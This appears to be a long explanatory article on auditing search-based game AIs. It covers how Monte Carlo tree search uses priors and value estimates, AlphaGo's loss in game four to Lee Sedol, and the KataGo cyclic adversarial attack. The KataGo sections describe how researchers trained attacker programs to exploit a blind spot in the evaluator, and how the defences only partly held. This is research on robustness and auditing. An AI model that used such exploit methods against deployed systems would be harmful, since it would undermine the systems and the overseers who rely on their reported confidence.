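# Auditing and steering AI systems through explicit search trees

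## How a search tree and a learned evaluator produce a decision

A search tree records the possible futures that an artificial intelligence (AI) system considers before it acts. Each node is a situation, such as a position on a chess board, and each branch is an action that leads from one situation to the next. Chess programs have built such trees for decades. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) lists robotics, drug discovery and self-driving cars among the other fields where engineers now develop or apply tree search.

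Other systems build no search tree. A pure policy is a neural network that maps a situation directly to an action, usually by giving every possible action a probability. Systems that do search can contain very similar networks. While developing the Go program AlphaGo, Google DeepMind tested a policy network without search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* reports that this network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move. The full AlphaGo added a tree search and won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Pachi.

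People responsible for such systems want to audit and steer them. Auditing means finding out why a system acted as it did and where it errs, and steering means changing what it does without retraining its networks. A pure policy gives an auditor only an input, an output and many unlabeled learned weights. A system that searches also produces a tree of options and expected replies, with a score for each. Whether the tree makes auditing and steering easier depends on what its numbers mean, which depends on how the search produces them.

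### One cycle of Monte Carlo tree search

The full tree of a game like Go is too large for any program to list. Silver and colleagues estimate about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which gives about 250^150 possible sequences. AlphaGo and its successors reduce the amount of searching with two learned components. The policy network gives each action a probability, called its prior, before any search takes place. The prior determines how much the search explores that action. The evaluator gives a position a score, called the value estimate, which is often a probability of winning. The search can then stop at that position instead of playing on to the end of the game.

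Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) combines the two. It grows the tree one path at a time, favouring branches that look good or have been explored little. For every branch, the program stores the prior, a visit count (how many times the search has passed through the branch) and the average of the value estimates below it. Each cycle of the search has four steps.

1. *Selection.* The program starts at the root, which is the present situation. At each node it follows the branch with the highest selection score, until it comes to a situation that the tree does not yet contain.
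2. *Expansion.* The program adds that situation as a new node. A transition model, the component that predicts the next situation from the present one and an action, supplies it. In Go and chess the transition model is simply the rules of the game. The policy network then gives a prior to every legal move from the new node, and each of these moves starts with zero visits.
3. *Evaluation.* The evaluator scores the new situation.
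4. *Backing up.* The program carries the score back along the path to the root. Every branch on the path gains one visit, and its average takes in the new score. A branch with four visits and an average of 0.60 that receives a score of 0.40 moves to five visits and an average of 0.56.

Programs evaluate new positions differently. AlphaGo scored a position by averaging the value network's output and the result of a fast game that the program played out to the end from there. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used a single network to produce both the priors and the value. Because one pass through that network covers both expansion and evaluation, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts three phases in AlphaGo Zero's search instead of four. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess, shogi and Go purely by playing against itself, also uses a single network for the priors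 and the value, as described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

### The selection score and the final choice

Everything in the first step hangs on the selection score. Cazenave (2021), in *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gives the usual formula, which in slightly shortened notation is

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

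where

- Q is the average value of the action so far, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is;
- P is the action's prior;
- N is the number of visits to the parent, the situation in which the choice arises;
- n is the number of visits to the action itself;
- c is a constant that the programmers set, and a larger c means more exploration.

The first term, Q, favors actions that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for actions that the policy network rates highly and that have had few visits. It grows slowly as visits to the parent accumulate and shrinks each time the action itself is visited. In *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the engineer Eric Jang told Dwarkesh Patel that Q alone would be enough if the program knew the whole tree. The search needs the bonus because the averages are incomplete while the tree is still growing.

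Suppose the parent has had 100 visits and c is 1. One move has an average of 0.55, a prior of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.61. Another has an average of 0.50, a prior of 0.3 and 20 visits, so its score is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/21, or about 0.64. The search visits the second move next because its score is higher, even though its average is lower.

When time runs out, the program plays the action with the most visits at the root, which can differ from the action with the highest average evaluation. Silver and colleagues chose the visit count for AlphaGo because it is less sensitive to outliers. Two lucky evaluations can give a move a high average, but it collects thousands of visits only if its score stays high as the search continues. When the two measures disagreed, AlphaGo searched for longer. AlphaZero played the most-visited move in matches, but during training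 it picked moves at random in proportion to their visits.

### Minimax on a small tree

Averaging over an opponent's possible replies can mislead, because the opponent will not choose among them at random. The classical method is minimax, which works backwards from the end of the tree and assumes that each side picks what is best for itself.

Take a tree two levels deep. The player can choose move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluator gives the player's chance of winning in the four final positions as 0.9 and 0.3 after A, and 0.6 and 0.5 after B. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.5. The player takes the larger of these and plays B. The line that is best for both sides, B followed by the reply worth 0.5, is the principal variation, and it is the nearest thing a search has to a plan. For a whole game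 the same rule becomes a recursion. On a scale from −1 to 1, the value of a finished game is its result, and the value of any other position is

v(s) = the maximum over actions a of −v(next position after a)

where the minus sign switches from one player's point of view to the other's.

Plain averaging would favour A, the worse move, because the replies to A average 0.6 and the replies to B average 0.55. MCTS mostly avoids this error because its selection step also runs at the opponent's nodes, where it favours moves that are good for the opponent. Visits below A therefore shift towards the reply worth 0.3. If that reply receives 90 of 100 visits, the average for A falls to 0.36. *Lecture 14* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2026) describes the tree as "mimicking a min-max tree".

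Minimax and averaging respond differently to a faulty evaluator. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly gives the position worth 0.3 an estimate of 0.8. Under minimax, A now looks worth 0.8, and this single error changes the move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks better because minimax carries the largest errors up to the root, while averaging tends to cancel errors in a large subtree. Errors cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low. If an evaluator misjudges every position of some kind in the same direction, averaging carries that error up the tree too.

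According to *Learning to Play* (2026), all strong chess and shogi programs before AlphaZero relied on alpha-beta search, which computes minimax but skips branches that cannot affect the result. Once the program has calculated that B is worth 0.5 and that one reply limits A to at most 0.3, it can skip the other reply to A. Skipping a branch is called pruning, and alpha-beta pruning provably does not change the minimax result.

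### How a low prior prunes a move

MCTS also prunes, mostly by giving a branch almost no visits, but without proof that the branch can safely be ignored. The selection formula shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, c is 1, and the program counts unvisited moves as 0. Suppose also that the rival moves' averages and bonuses add up to about 0.6. After N visits to its parent, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.01 scores 0 + 0.01 × √N / 1. This exceeds 0.6 only when √N exceeds 60, so the move gets its first visit after about 3,600 visits to its parent. With a prior of 0.1, the wait would be about 36 visits. Because of the square root, dividing the prior by ten multiplies the wait by a hundred.

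The move's quality has no effect on the search until that first visit. If the evaluator then returns 0.2, the move's score drops to 0.2 + 0.01 × 60/2 = 0.5, and the second visit comes only after about 6,400 visits to the parent. If the evaluator returns 0.9, the score rises to 1.2 and the search visits the move again immediately. The search therefore treats a winning move and a blunder with the same low prior the same way for the first 3,600 visits to the parent. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, too few to reach such a move under these settings, and its developers added random noise to the priors at the root so that unlikely moves got some exploration. Deeper in the tree, each node receives only a fraction of the root's visits, so moves with low priors are even less likely to be explored.

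The figure of 3,600 depends on the starting value of an unvisited move, a setting that is easy to overlook. Programs set it differently. Cazenave reports that AlphaGo used 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is the midpoint and not a loss. The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) defaults to the parent's value minus 0.33 on the same scale, according to its *Engine parameters* page. The table converts these values to the example's 0-to-1 scale, keeps c at 1 and the rivals at 0.6, and sets the parent's average to 0.55.

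| Starting value of an unvisited move | Value in the example | Visits to the parent before the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| A loss | 0 | about 3,600 |
| Parent's value minus an offset (Lc0's default) | 0.385 | about 460 |
| Middle of the scale (AlphaGo) | 0.5 | about 100 |
| Parent's average | 0.55 | about 25 |

Jacob, Wu, Farina and colleagues (2021) complain in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that major publications have sometimes not documented the starting value they give unvisited moves. They add that a longer search does not remove the problem, since the deeper parts of a tree always contain many such moves. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) reports that readers of the AlphaZero papers could not tell whether a starting value of 0 meant a draw or a loss. Treating unvisited moves as draws made the Crazyhouse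 program waste effort on untried moves in positions where it was already losing.

The setting also affects playing strength. In Cazenave's Go matches, at 32 evaluations per move, a program with a fixed starting value won 13% of its games against one that used the average of the moves already explored. At 256 evaluations, it won less than 2%. *MiniZero* (2023) uses different rules for different games. Its board-game version averages the visited moves together with one imaginary loss, while its Atari version leaves out the loss to encourage exploration. Anyone who finds an unvisited move in a log needs to know which rule the program used before drawing a conclusion from the lack of visits.

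### What a log of the search can hold

The documentation of KataGo, an open-source Go program, includes a log of one 500-visit search. White is to move, and the win rates appear to be Black's, so a lower number is better for White.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Win rate | Length of predicted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 0.893 | 495 | 0.867 | 11 moves |
| D4 | 0.022 | 2 | 0.937 | 2 moves |
| Q16 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.939 | 1 move |
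| D16 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.935 | 1 move |

The log shows much of the search, including the favoured move, the line of play the program expects to follow, and how much worse it estimates the alternatives to be. It also shows how thin the evidence against the alternatives is. The evaluation of D4 is based on two visits, and the policy network had nearly determined the choice before the search began. A setting in KataGo's configuration file determines whose point of view the win rates reflect, and a reader who took them for White's would draw the opposite conclusion from the same table.

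KataGo can also report the win rate its network gives without any search, which shows how far the search moved the estimate, and it can list the visits at each step of the principal variation. Lc0 has an option that prints the average value, the network's own value, the visit count, the exploration bonus and the prior of every candidate move. Since each node stands for a situation, a log can also include the predicted situations, which in a board game are positions that anyone can set up and inspect. Whether a reader can interpret the predicted situations depends on the transition model. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, searches over latent states, which are lists of learned numbers with no assigned meaning.

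Silver and colleagues published an early example of such a record, for one AlphaGo move in an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui. It shows the value network's estimate for every possible next position, the average values after search, the move priors, the share of visits each move received and the principal variation, which is the line of play the search predicted. Fan Hui played a different reply from the one predicted, but said in his commentary after the game that he preferred the predicted move. A policy that outputs only its next move provides no predicted line to compare with later play.

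None of these logs shows why a network gave the number it gave. AlphaZero's network takes in a chess position as 119 grids of numbers and outputs 4,672 move probabilities and a single value. The log can record that the value was 0.87, but not that it was high because the king was safe, since no part of the network was designed to represent king safety. This gap comes from the learned evaluator, which a tree search does not require. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero defeated in 2017, then used a weighted sum of handwritten features, including material, pawn structure and king safety. An auditor could break down its score for a quiet position into the contribution of each feature.

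### The rule and the numbers that go into it

A decision by search therefore has two parts, one much easier to inspect than the other. The rule that turns the numbers into an action is a few lines of code. Given the priors, the averages, the visit counts, the constant c and the starting value for unvisited moves, anyone can recompute which branch the search had to take next and which action it had to play. The networks that supply the priors and value estimates are as opaque as a pure policy, and the policy network is itself a pure policy whose output guides the search.

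An auditor can partly trace why KataGo chose Q5. The program played Q5 because it had the most visits, and it had the most visits because its prior was 0.89 and its value held up as the search went deeper. The log doesn't show why the prior was 0.89 or why any position at the edge of the tree received its value estimate.

Replaying the rule also requires a full record of the original run because, as Baier and Kaisers warn, the same algorithm can build a different tree and reach a different decision on the same problem. AlphaGo's runs could differ because its playouts were partly random, it randomly rotated or reflected each position before evaluating it, and its 40 simultaneous search threads affected one another's choices depending on their timing.

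Users can steer the search without retraining the network. In KataGo, they can forbid either player certain moves down to a chosen depth, allow only listed moves, or flatten the priors at the root so that the search spreads across more moves. A programmer can also restrict a policy used without search by setting the probability of an unwanted action to zero, as AlphaZero does with illegal moves. This mask affects only the next action, whereas a ban in the search tree also covers actions several steps ahead, so the choice of the next action takes them into account.

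### The case for the tree and the case against it

Those who favour explicit search can point to the information in the tree, which Baier and Kaisers say includes the program's plans and expectations, its model of which actions are possible and what follows from them, and statistics on which futures it explored and how deeply. A person can compare the subtrees of two moves to investigate why the program chose one over the other, or check a predicted reply against the actual one. They can also tell whether the search examined a move and scored it low or never examined it. These two faults need different remedies, but they look the same in the output of a pure policy.

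One objection to auditing a system through its search tree is the tree's size. AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second with a minute for each move, or nearly five million positions per decision. Somebody has to reduce these to a few lines before a person can read them, and the reduction determines what that person sees. The numbers in those lines come from networks that nobody can read, and a wrong value estimate looks the same in the log as a right one. Low priors keep some moves out of the tree altogether, so the log may omit the move that mattered. A tidy principal variation may also make a reader more confident than the evidence justifies.

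## AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth it played black, so it made the odd-numbered moves. At move 78 Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones. AlphaGo answered badly and resigned after move 180. DeepMind published a few of the program's internal numbers, which makes the loss an early test of what an auditor can learn from such numbers.

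### When the value estimate fell

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, commented on Twitter during the game. According to Inverse, he first wrote that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87" and later placed the mistake at move 79. NPR (2016) quotes his explanation that he was describing the output of the value network, AlphaGo's evaluator: "It was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87."

A sharp fall in a value curve marks the point at which the evaluator detected the damage, which can come later than the mistake that caused it. In this game, the fall came eight moves after the mistake. To identify the mistake itself, a person who knows Go or a stronger program has to judge the earlier moves.

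Go players soon assessed the wedge and AlphaGo's reply at K10. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a Go forum discussion, Solomon argued that L10 was stronger and would have left Lee worse off. L10 was hard to find, and another contributor noted that a professional watching the game had missed it too. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reported that Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, was convinced a day later that Lee's celebrated move didn't work. A later review by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), supports his view, since KataGo still gives Black (AlphaGo) a comfortable lead after the wedge.

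If these judgments are right, an estimate near 70% was reasonable just after move 78, because Black still had a good reply. The estimate became wrong when AlphaGo played K10 and stayed wrong until about move 87.

### How a low prior could have starved the wedge of visits

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. The figure probably comes from the policy network. Silver and colleagues describe the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui five months earlier. Its policy network learned from about 30 million positions in human games to predict an expert's next move, and it predicted 57% of them correctly. The search adjusted these probabilities with a temperature setting before using them as priors, so the prior for move 78 was very low but not necessarily 1 in 10,000.

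The selection formula shows the effect of a prior of that size. Suppose that c is 1 and that, when Lee has to choose move 78, his ordinary moves are worth 0.30 to him, matching the 70% for Black, and score 0.35 with the exploration bonus. AlphaGo started unvisited moves at the middle of the scale, which is 0.5 here. Because Lee is behind, any untried move scores higher than the tried ones, so the wedge gets its first visit at once.

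If the evaluator gives the wedge 0.30 on the first visit, the same as the other moves, the search visits it a second time only after about a million visits to the position, and only about 20 times in a hundred million. If the first visit had returned 0.60, the search would have returned to the wedge immediately. A low prior therefore leaves a strong move with few visits only if the evaluator also underrates it.

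The missing visits could have hurt AlphaGo because it reused its search tree. Silver and colleagues explain that the program kept the subtree below the move actually played and discarded the rest, and that the match version continued searching during the opponent's turn. AlphaGo therefore started with a lot of existing analysis after an expected move, but would have had very little after the wedge. Uberdude, a contributor to Solomon's thread, proposed this explanation. According to a chart of thinking times linked by another contributor, yoyoma, AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79 and longer on move 87.

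This account is an inference from the formula and one published probability. Neither Google nor Hassabis gave a visit count for move 78. The account is also incomplete, because once Lee had played the wedge, the resulting position became the root of the search and the wedge's prior no longer limited the search. AlphaGo then had a minute to compare K10 with L10 and chose K10. A low prior could explain that choice only if it belonged to L10 or to one of Lee's strong replies to K10, and Google and Hassabis did not give those priors.

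### Move 37 and the same probability

In game two, AlphaGo had played move 37, which Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

AlphaGo played move 37 even though its policy network gave the move a low prior. Under the assumptions of the previous section, with rival moves scoring 0.6 and unvisited moves starting at 0.5, the search makes about a million visits to other moves before it first visits a move with that prior. The evaluations of the positions after move 37 presumably stayed high enough for it to receive the most visits.

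The same number came before one of AlphaGo's most admired moves and before its only loss of the match. The number estimates how likely people are to play a move, and a move that people rarely play can be good or bad. In game two the unlikely move was AlphaGo's own option, so its search could discover the move's value at any time before AlphaGo had to choose. In game four the unlikely move was Lee's, and AlphaGo needed to detect the danger before he did.

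An auditor could not have used the policy network's probability for a move as a simple alarm. A rule that blocked AlphaGo from playing any move below 1 in 1,000 would have blocked move 37. A list of unlikely replies for Lee would have been long, because the network gives most of its probability to a few of the many legal moves.

### What the developers found and fixed

Hassabis told reporters after the game, "We're not sure what happened yet," according to Inverse. The next day, Garlock found senior members of the team still trying to understand the mistake. They had gone over key points with Redmond after the game and again at breakfast. The team had access to the program's own numbers but evidently did not find the cause quickly.

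The fullest public account comes from a talk that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, gave at Leiden University on June 29, 2016. yoyoma posted notes from the video in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016). Huang listed two possible causes on a slide, with a question mark after each. One was a horizon effect, meaning the answer lay too deep in the tree for the search to reach. The other was a weakness in the value network, caused by too few similar positions in its training set. According to the slide, the latest version no longer had the problem, and Huang said the program now played correctly after move 78. As far as yoyoma could tell, the team had mostly just trained it more.

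AlphaGo's value network might have lacked such positions because of how it was trained. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, it learned from 30 million positions, each from a separate game that a policy network had played against itself. That policy network started as a copy of the one trained on human games. If the self-play network almost never plays a certain kind of move, the value network gets almost no practice with the positions that follow, so the prior and the value network can both misjudge the same move.

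The fix does not show which of Huang's explanations was right, because further training can change both networks and therefore the shape of the tree. A cleaner test would put the newer value network into the version that lost and change nothing else. If that hybrid played L10, the problem was probably in the old value network. Such a swap is possible because AlphaGo's components are separate, but yoyoma's notes on the talk don't mention one.

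The team had known about this type of failure before the match. Hsu (2020) summarizes an interview in which David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said that "holes" appeared in roughly one game in five and that he had correctly predicted a loss of this kind. That rate, which covers many games, was a better warning than anything Hassabis reported from game four. Silver argues in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* that a complex system has to learn to correct its own errors through more rounds of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The developers repaired AlphaGo by retraining it, and the accounts of the repair mention no change to the search.

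### What the numbers gave an auditor

The value estimate still narrowed the investigation considerably. With only the moves of the 180-move game, which ended in resignation, someone would have needed strong Go knowledge to find where it turned. The estimate fell at move 87, which suggested that the mistake came shortly before. A program that plays a poor move with an estimate of 20% may already be losing, but AlphaGo's estimate was near 70% when it played K10, so it had misjudged the position. This suggests a fault in the evaluator, although a search too shallow to reach the refutation would produce the same pattern.

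None of this helped while the game could still be saved, because an operator watching the estimate between moves 79 and 86 would have thought the program was comfortably ahead.

Game five shows that the operator also could not have treated a steady estimate after a strange move as a sign of trouble. *Game 5*, a commentary by Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016), describes an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed a group of AlphaGo's own stones. It looked like another blunder, but Fan Hui checked the program's data and found that the win rate had barely moved. AlphaGo's estimate passed 70% within about ten moves, and the program won the game. The estimate held steady after a ruinous move in game four and after a survivable one in game five, so an observer would have needed an independent judgment of the position to tell the two apart.

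From the 1 in 10,000 figure, an operator could have seen at move 78 that the game had entered a position the policy network had rated unlikely. AlphaGo already extended its search when visit counts and average values favored different moves, but the chart of thinking times suggests that a surprising reply did not trigger extra search. Adding such a trigger would have been easy, but it is doubtful that it would have saved the game. yoyoma thought the position was too unclear, too deep into the tree, for longer thinking to help.

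### What a pure policy could also have supplied

The figures that Google and Hassabis released came from the networks, which can produce such figures without a search. A pure policy with an added value output could therefore have produced similar figures, including a high estimate at move 79 and a later fall, though the timing might have differed. Hassabis did not specify whether his 70% was the network's score for the position on the board or an average over positions in the tree, and an average would include some lookahead.

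| Information about game four | Where it comes from | Could a policy with a value output supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a human playing move 78 | Policy network | Yes |
| Estimate near 70%, then a fall | Value network | Yes, perhaps with different timing |
| Visits to the wedge before Lee played it | Search | No |
| Visits to K10 and L10 before move 79 | Search | No |
| Expected play after K10 | Search | Only as an unsearched guess |

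The last three rows are the most relevant to Huang's two explanations. If L10 received only a handful of visits, the search had hardly examined the right move. If it received thousands and still scored below K10, the evaluator was wrong or the search was too shallow. The principal variation after K10 would have shown which replies AlphaGo predicted from Lee. A policy can also produce a line if a program plays the policy's most probable moves for both sides, but no search has compared that line with alternatives.

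The principal variation might also have given an earlier warning than the value estimate did. Lee made four moves (80, 82, 84 and 86) between AlphaGo's mistake and the fall in its value estimate. An operator could have compared each move with the reply the search had predicted, and a run of wrong predictions would have been a reason to distrust the 70% estimate.

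## KataGo and the cyclic attack: confident value estimates that were wrong

AlphaGo lost only one game to Lee Sedol, and its developers released few of the program's numbers. KataGo allows a better test because its code and networks are public and researchers can make it repeat a mistake thousands of times. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained to play against KataGo that beat it in nearly every game but lost to a human novice. For most of each game it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%.

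### How the attacker learned

The attacker is a small neural network with its own tree search. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, whereas the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its training therefore rewarded any play that beat KataGo, whether or not it was good Go. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. In its tree search, the attacker sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network.

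An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo that played without search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

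Wang and colleagues' first attacker exploited the rule that two passes in a row end a game of Go. KataGo without search passed when it would lose under the scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, which discovered the cyclic attack.

### A ring of stones

Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A cyclic group forms a closed ring. The attacker gets KataGo to make one by placing a few stones that look lost and letting KataGo surround them. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties.

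In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and the game with a move that someone with only a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

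David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the information can travel back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. In a comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, a forum post about attempts to fix the weakness, Wu adds that cyclic groups are rare in games KataGo plays against itself, so the network has had too few examples to learn them well.

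Small changes to a position show that the ring itself causes the error. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) presents a constructed position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning. A version of KataGo with a different type of network gave White a 79.9% chance of winning after 512 visits. Swapping one stone broke the ring and lowered that estimate to 1.7%.

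Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of KataGo's network, layer by layer, on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a ring and one without. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few of the 256 channels (grids with one number for each point on the board) differed strongly. The same channels changed after KataGo's developers trained it on cyclic positions. The error may begin in earlier layers, and the comparison does not show what these channels compute, so Wu's explanation remains a hypothesis. The researchers analyzed the network without search and could have done the same with a pure policy.

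### The win estimate before the capture

KataGo's estimate often collapsed just one move before its ring was captured, when it was usually too late to save the game. In a sample of 25 games in which KataGo had a modest search budget, its last chance to save the game came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo as still confident of victory "many moves after it has irreversibly lost". AlphaGo's estimate had also fallen several moves too late, but from a less confident level of about 70%.

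In some games, KataGo's estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. The attacker's value network, which had trained on many games with rings, gave less extreme estimates that changed more slowly. This shows that a neural network can judge these positions better when its training includes them.

### Win rates with and without search

KataGo without search is a pure policy, so the attack can be used to compare a policy directly with the same policy plus tree search. Wang and colleagues report these results for the strongest KataGo network of 2022, without the ban on early passing.

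| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search makes KataGo much stronger in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional and that with more than 128 visits it surpasses every human. Against the attacker, however, KataGo won only 27 of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits. It still lost most of its games with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% and then 72% at the two largest budgets. The decline from 97.3% is too large to be chance, but the drop from 82% to 72% could be, because only 50 games were played at each of those two budgets.

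Search worked far better against the passing attack. That attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, but could no longer exploit it when KataGo used 32 visits. The likely reason is that two passes end the game, so even a tiny tree contains the finished position. KataGo scores that position by the rules instead of using the network's estimate, which lets the search correct the network's error.

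### Why more search helped only in part

In a cyclic attack, the decisive capture is much deeper in the tree, and the evaluator rates the ring as safe in nearly every position before it. Suppose the search makes 1,000 visits below a losing move. If 990 stop before the capture and receive 0.99, and 10 get past it and receive 0.01, the average is still 0.98, so the refutation barely lowers the value at the root even though the tree contains it.

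The evaluator also affects which moves the search explores. If it rates the ring as safe, an opponent's move that fills one of the ring's liberties looks like a wasted turn and gets few visits, so the search rarely explores the line that would expose the error. More visits help once enough of them get past the capture, because the evaluator is then scoring positions where the stones are already gone. The search then visits that line more often, and the average falls.

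The attacker's win rates in the table could have fallen with more search even if KataGo judged rings no better, because the attacker predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten positions from games KataGo lost, each at its last chance to win, and varied only the number of visits. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It ranked a winning move first in two positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

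These positions came from an attacker trained against at most 256 visits. The final attacker, which had faced much more search, set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the last saving move came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, two moves earlier than in the games with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

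Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly offers two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. KataGo's developer describes this as a blind spot in both the policy and the value estimate, but one that is only two or three moves deep and easier for search to fix than the cyclic weakness. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell quickly above about 1,000. In a cyclic attack, the deciding move can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can respond to a larger search budget with a longer trap.

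### Three defences and a partial fix

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker, which had won almost every game, won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

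Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's network of December 2023. KataGo's developers added the attacker's positions to the training data, and its win rate fell to 3% against the network of May 2024. Another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring, then beat that network in 75% of games. The developers could stop each known attack, but the network did not learn that, in general, a ring of stones can be captured, which human players learn easily.

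The second defence automated this contest. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but, at 4,096 visits, lost 59% of games to a new one. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited how many attacks the defender could learn from.

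For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step, and this fits Wu's account of the double counting. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals but had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that only plays itself rarely meets positions it has no reason to create.

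The table gives the win rate of an attacker trained against each defended network.

| Defended network | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 75% | 56% |
| Final defender after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not listed | 78% |

The rows are not a ranking of the defences, because each figure also depends on how good an attack the researchers found. For example, the attacker with the oblong ring won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained specifically against that network. All the defences made attacks harder to find or less reliable, and search still helped. But the strongest attackers remained effective at search budgets that Tseng and colleagues consider superhuman for all four networks.

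*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers and reduces the weakness further. It cut the cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70.4% to 23.9% and more than halved the error in the value estimates for cyclic positions. These figures come from tests with an existing attacker, and KataGo's history suggests that an attacker trained against ResTNet would do better.

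The 97% win rate of 2022 is therefore out of date for current KataGo networks, but published tests show that the weakness has been reduced but not eliminated. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type of network that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, so their results do not show how well it resists a new attacker.

### How many opinions a tree contains

Someone who audited KataGo shortly before a capture could have found thousands of positions in its tree, nearly all scored as wins, and a long predicted line consistent with those scores. Because one network produced every score, their agreement was weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent evaluations would have been.

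Statistics offers a way to measure the problem. Treat each of n leaves as an opinion on who is winning, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two leaves. The average of the n opinions is then as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and 1,000 leaves count as 1,000 opinions. If r is 0.5, they count as about two, and ten million leaves still count as about two. Nobody has measured r for KataGo's trees. In a position with a ring it is presumably high, because most of the leaves contain the same ring.

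A second Go program may not provide an independent check either. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that normally beat the best humans. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack from the game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move without computer help. Both programs learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, so if both had rated a ring as safe, an auditor would have had only weak evidence that it was.

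Better checks use information that does not come from the evaluator. An auditor can change a stone that should not matter and see whether the estimate jumps. This test works equally well on a pure policy with a value output. The tree also lets a person follow the predicted line on a board and count the ring's liberties by hand, which exposes the error even if the search never reached the capture, provided the person thinks to look at the ring.

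## Searching a strategy game agent's trees for false predictions

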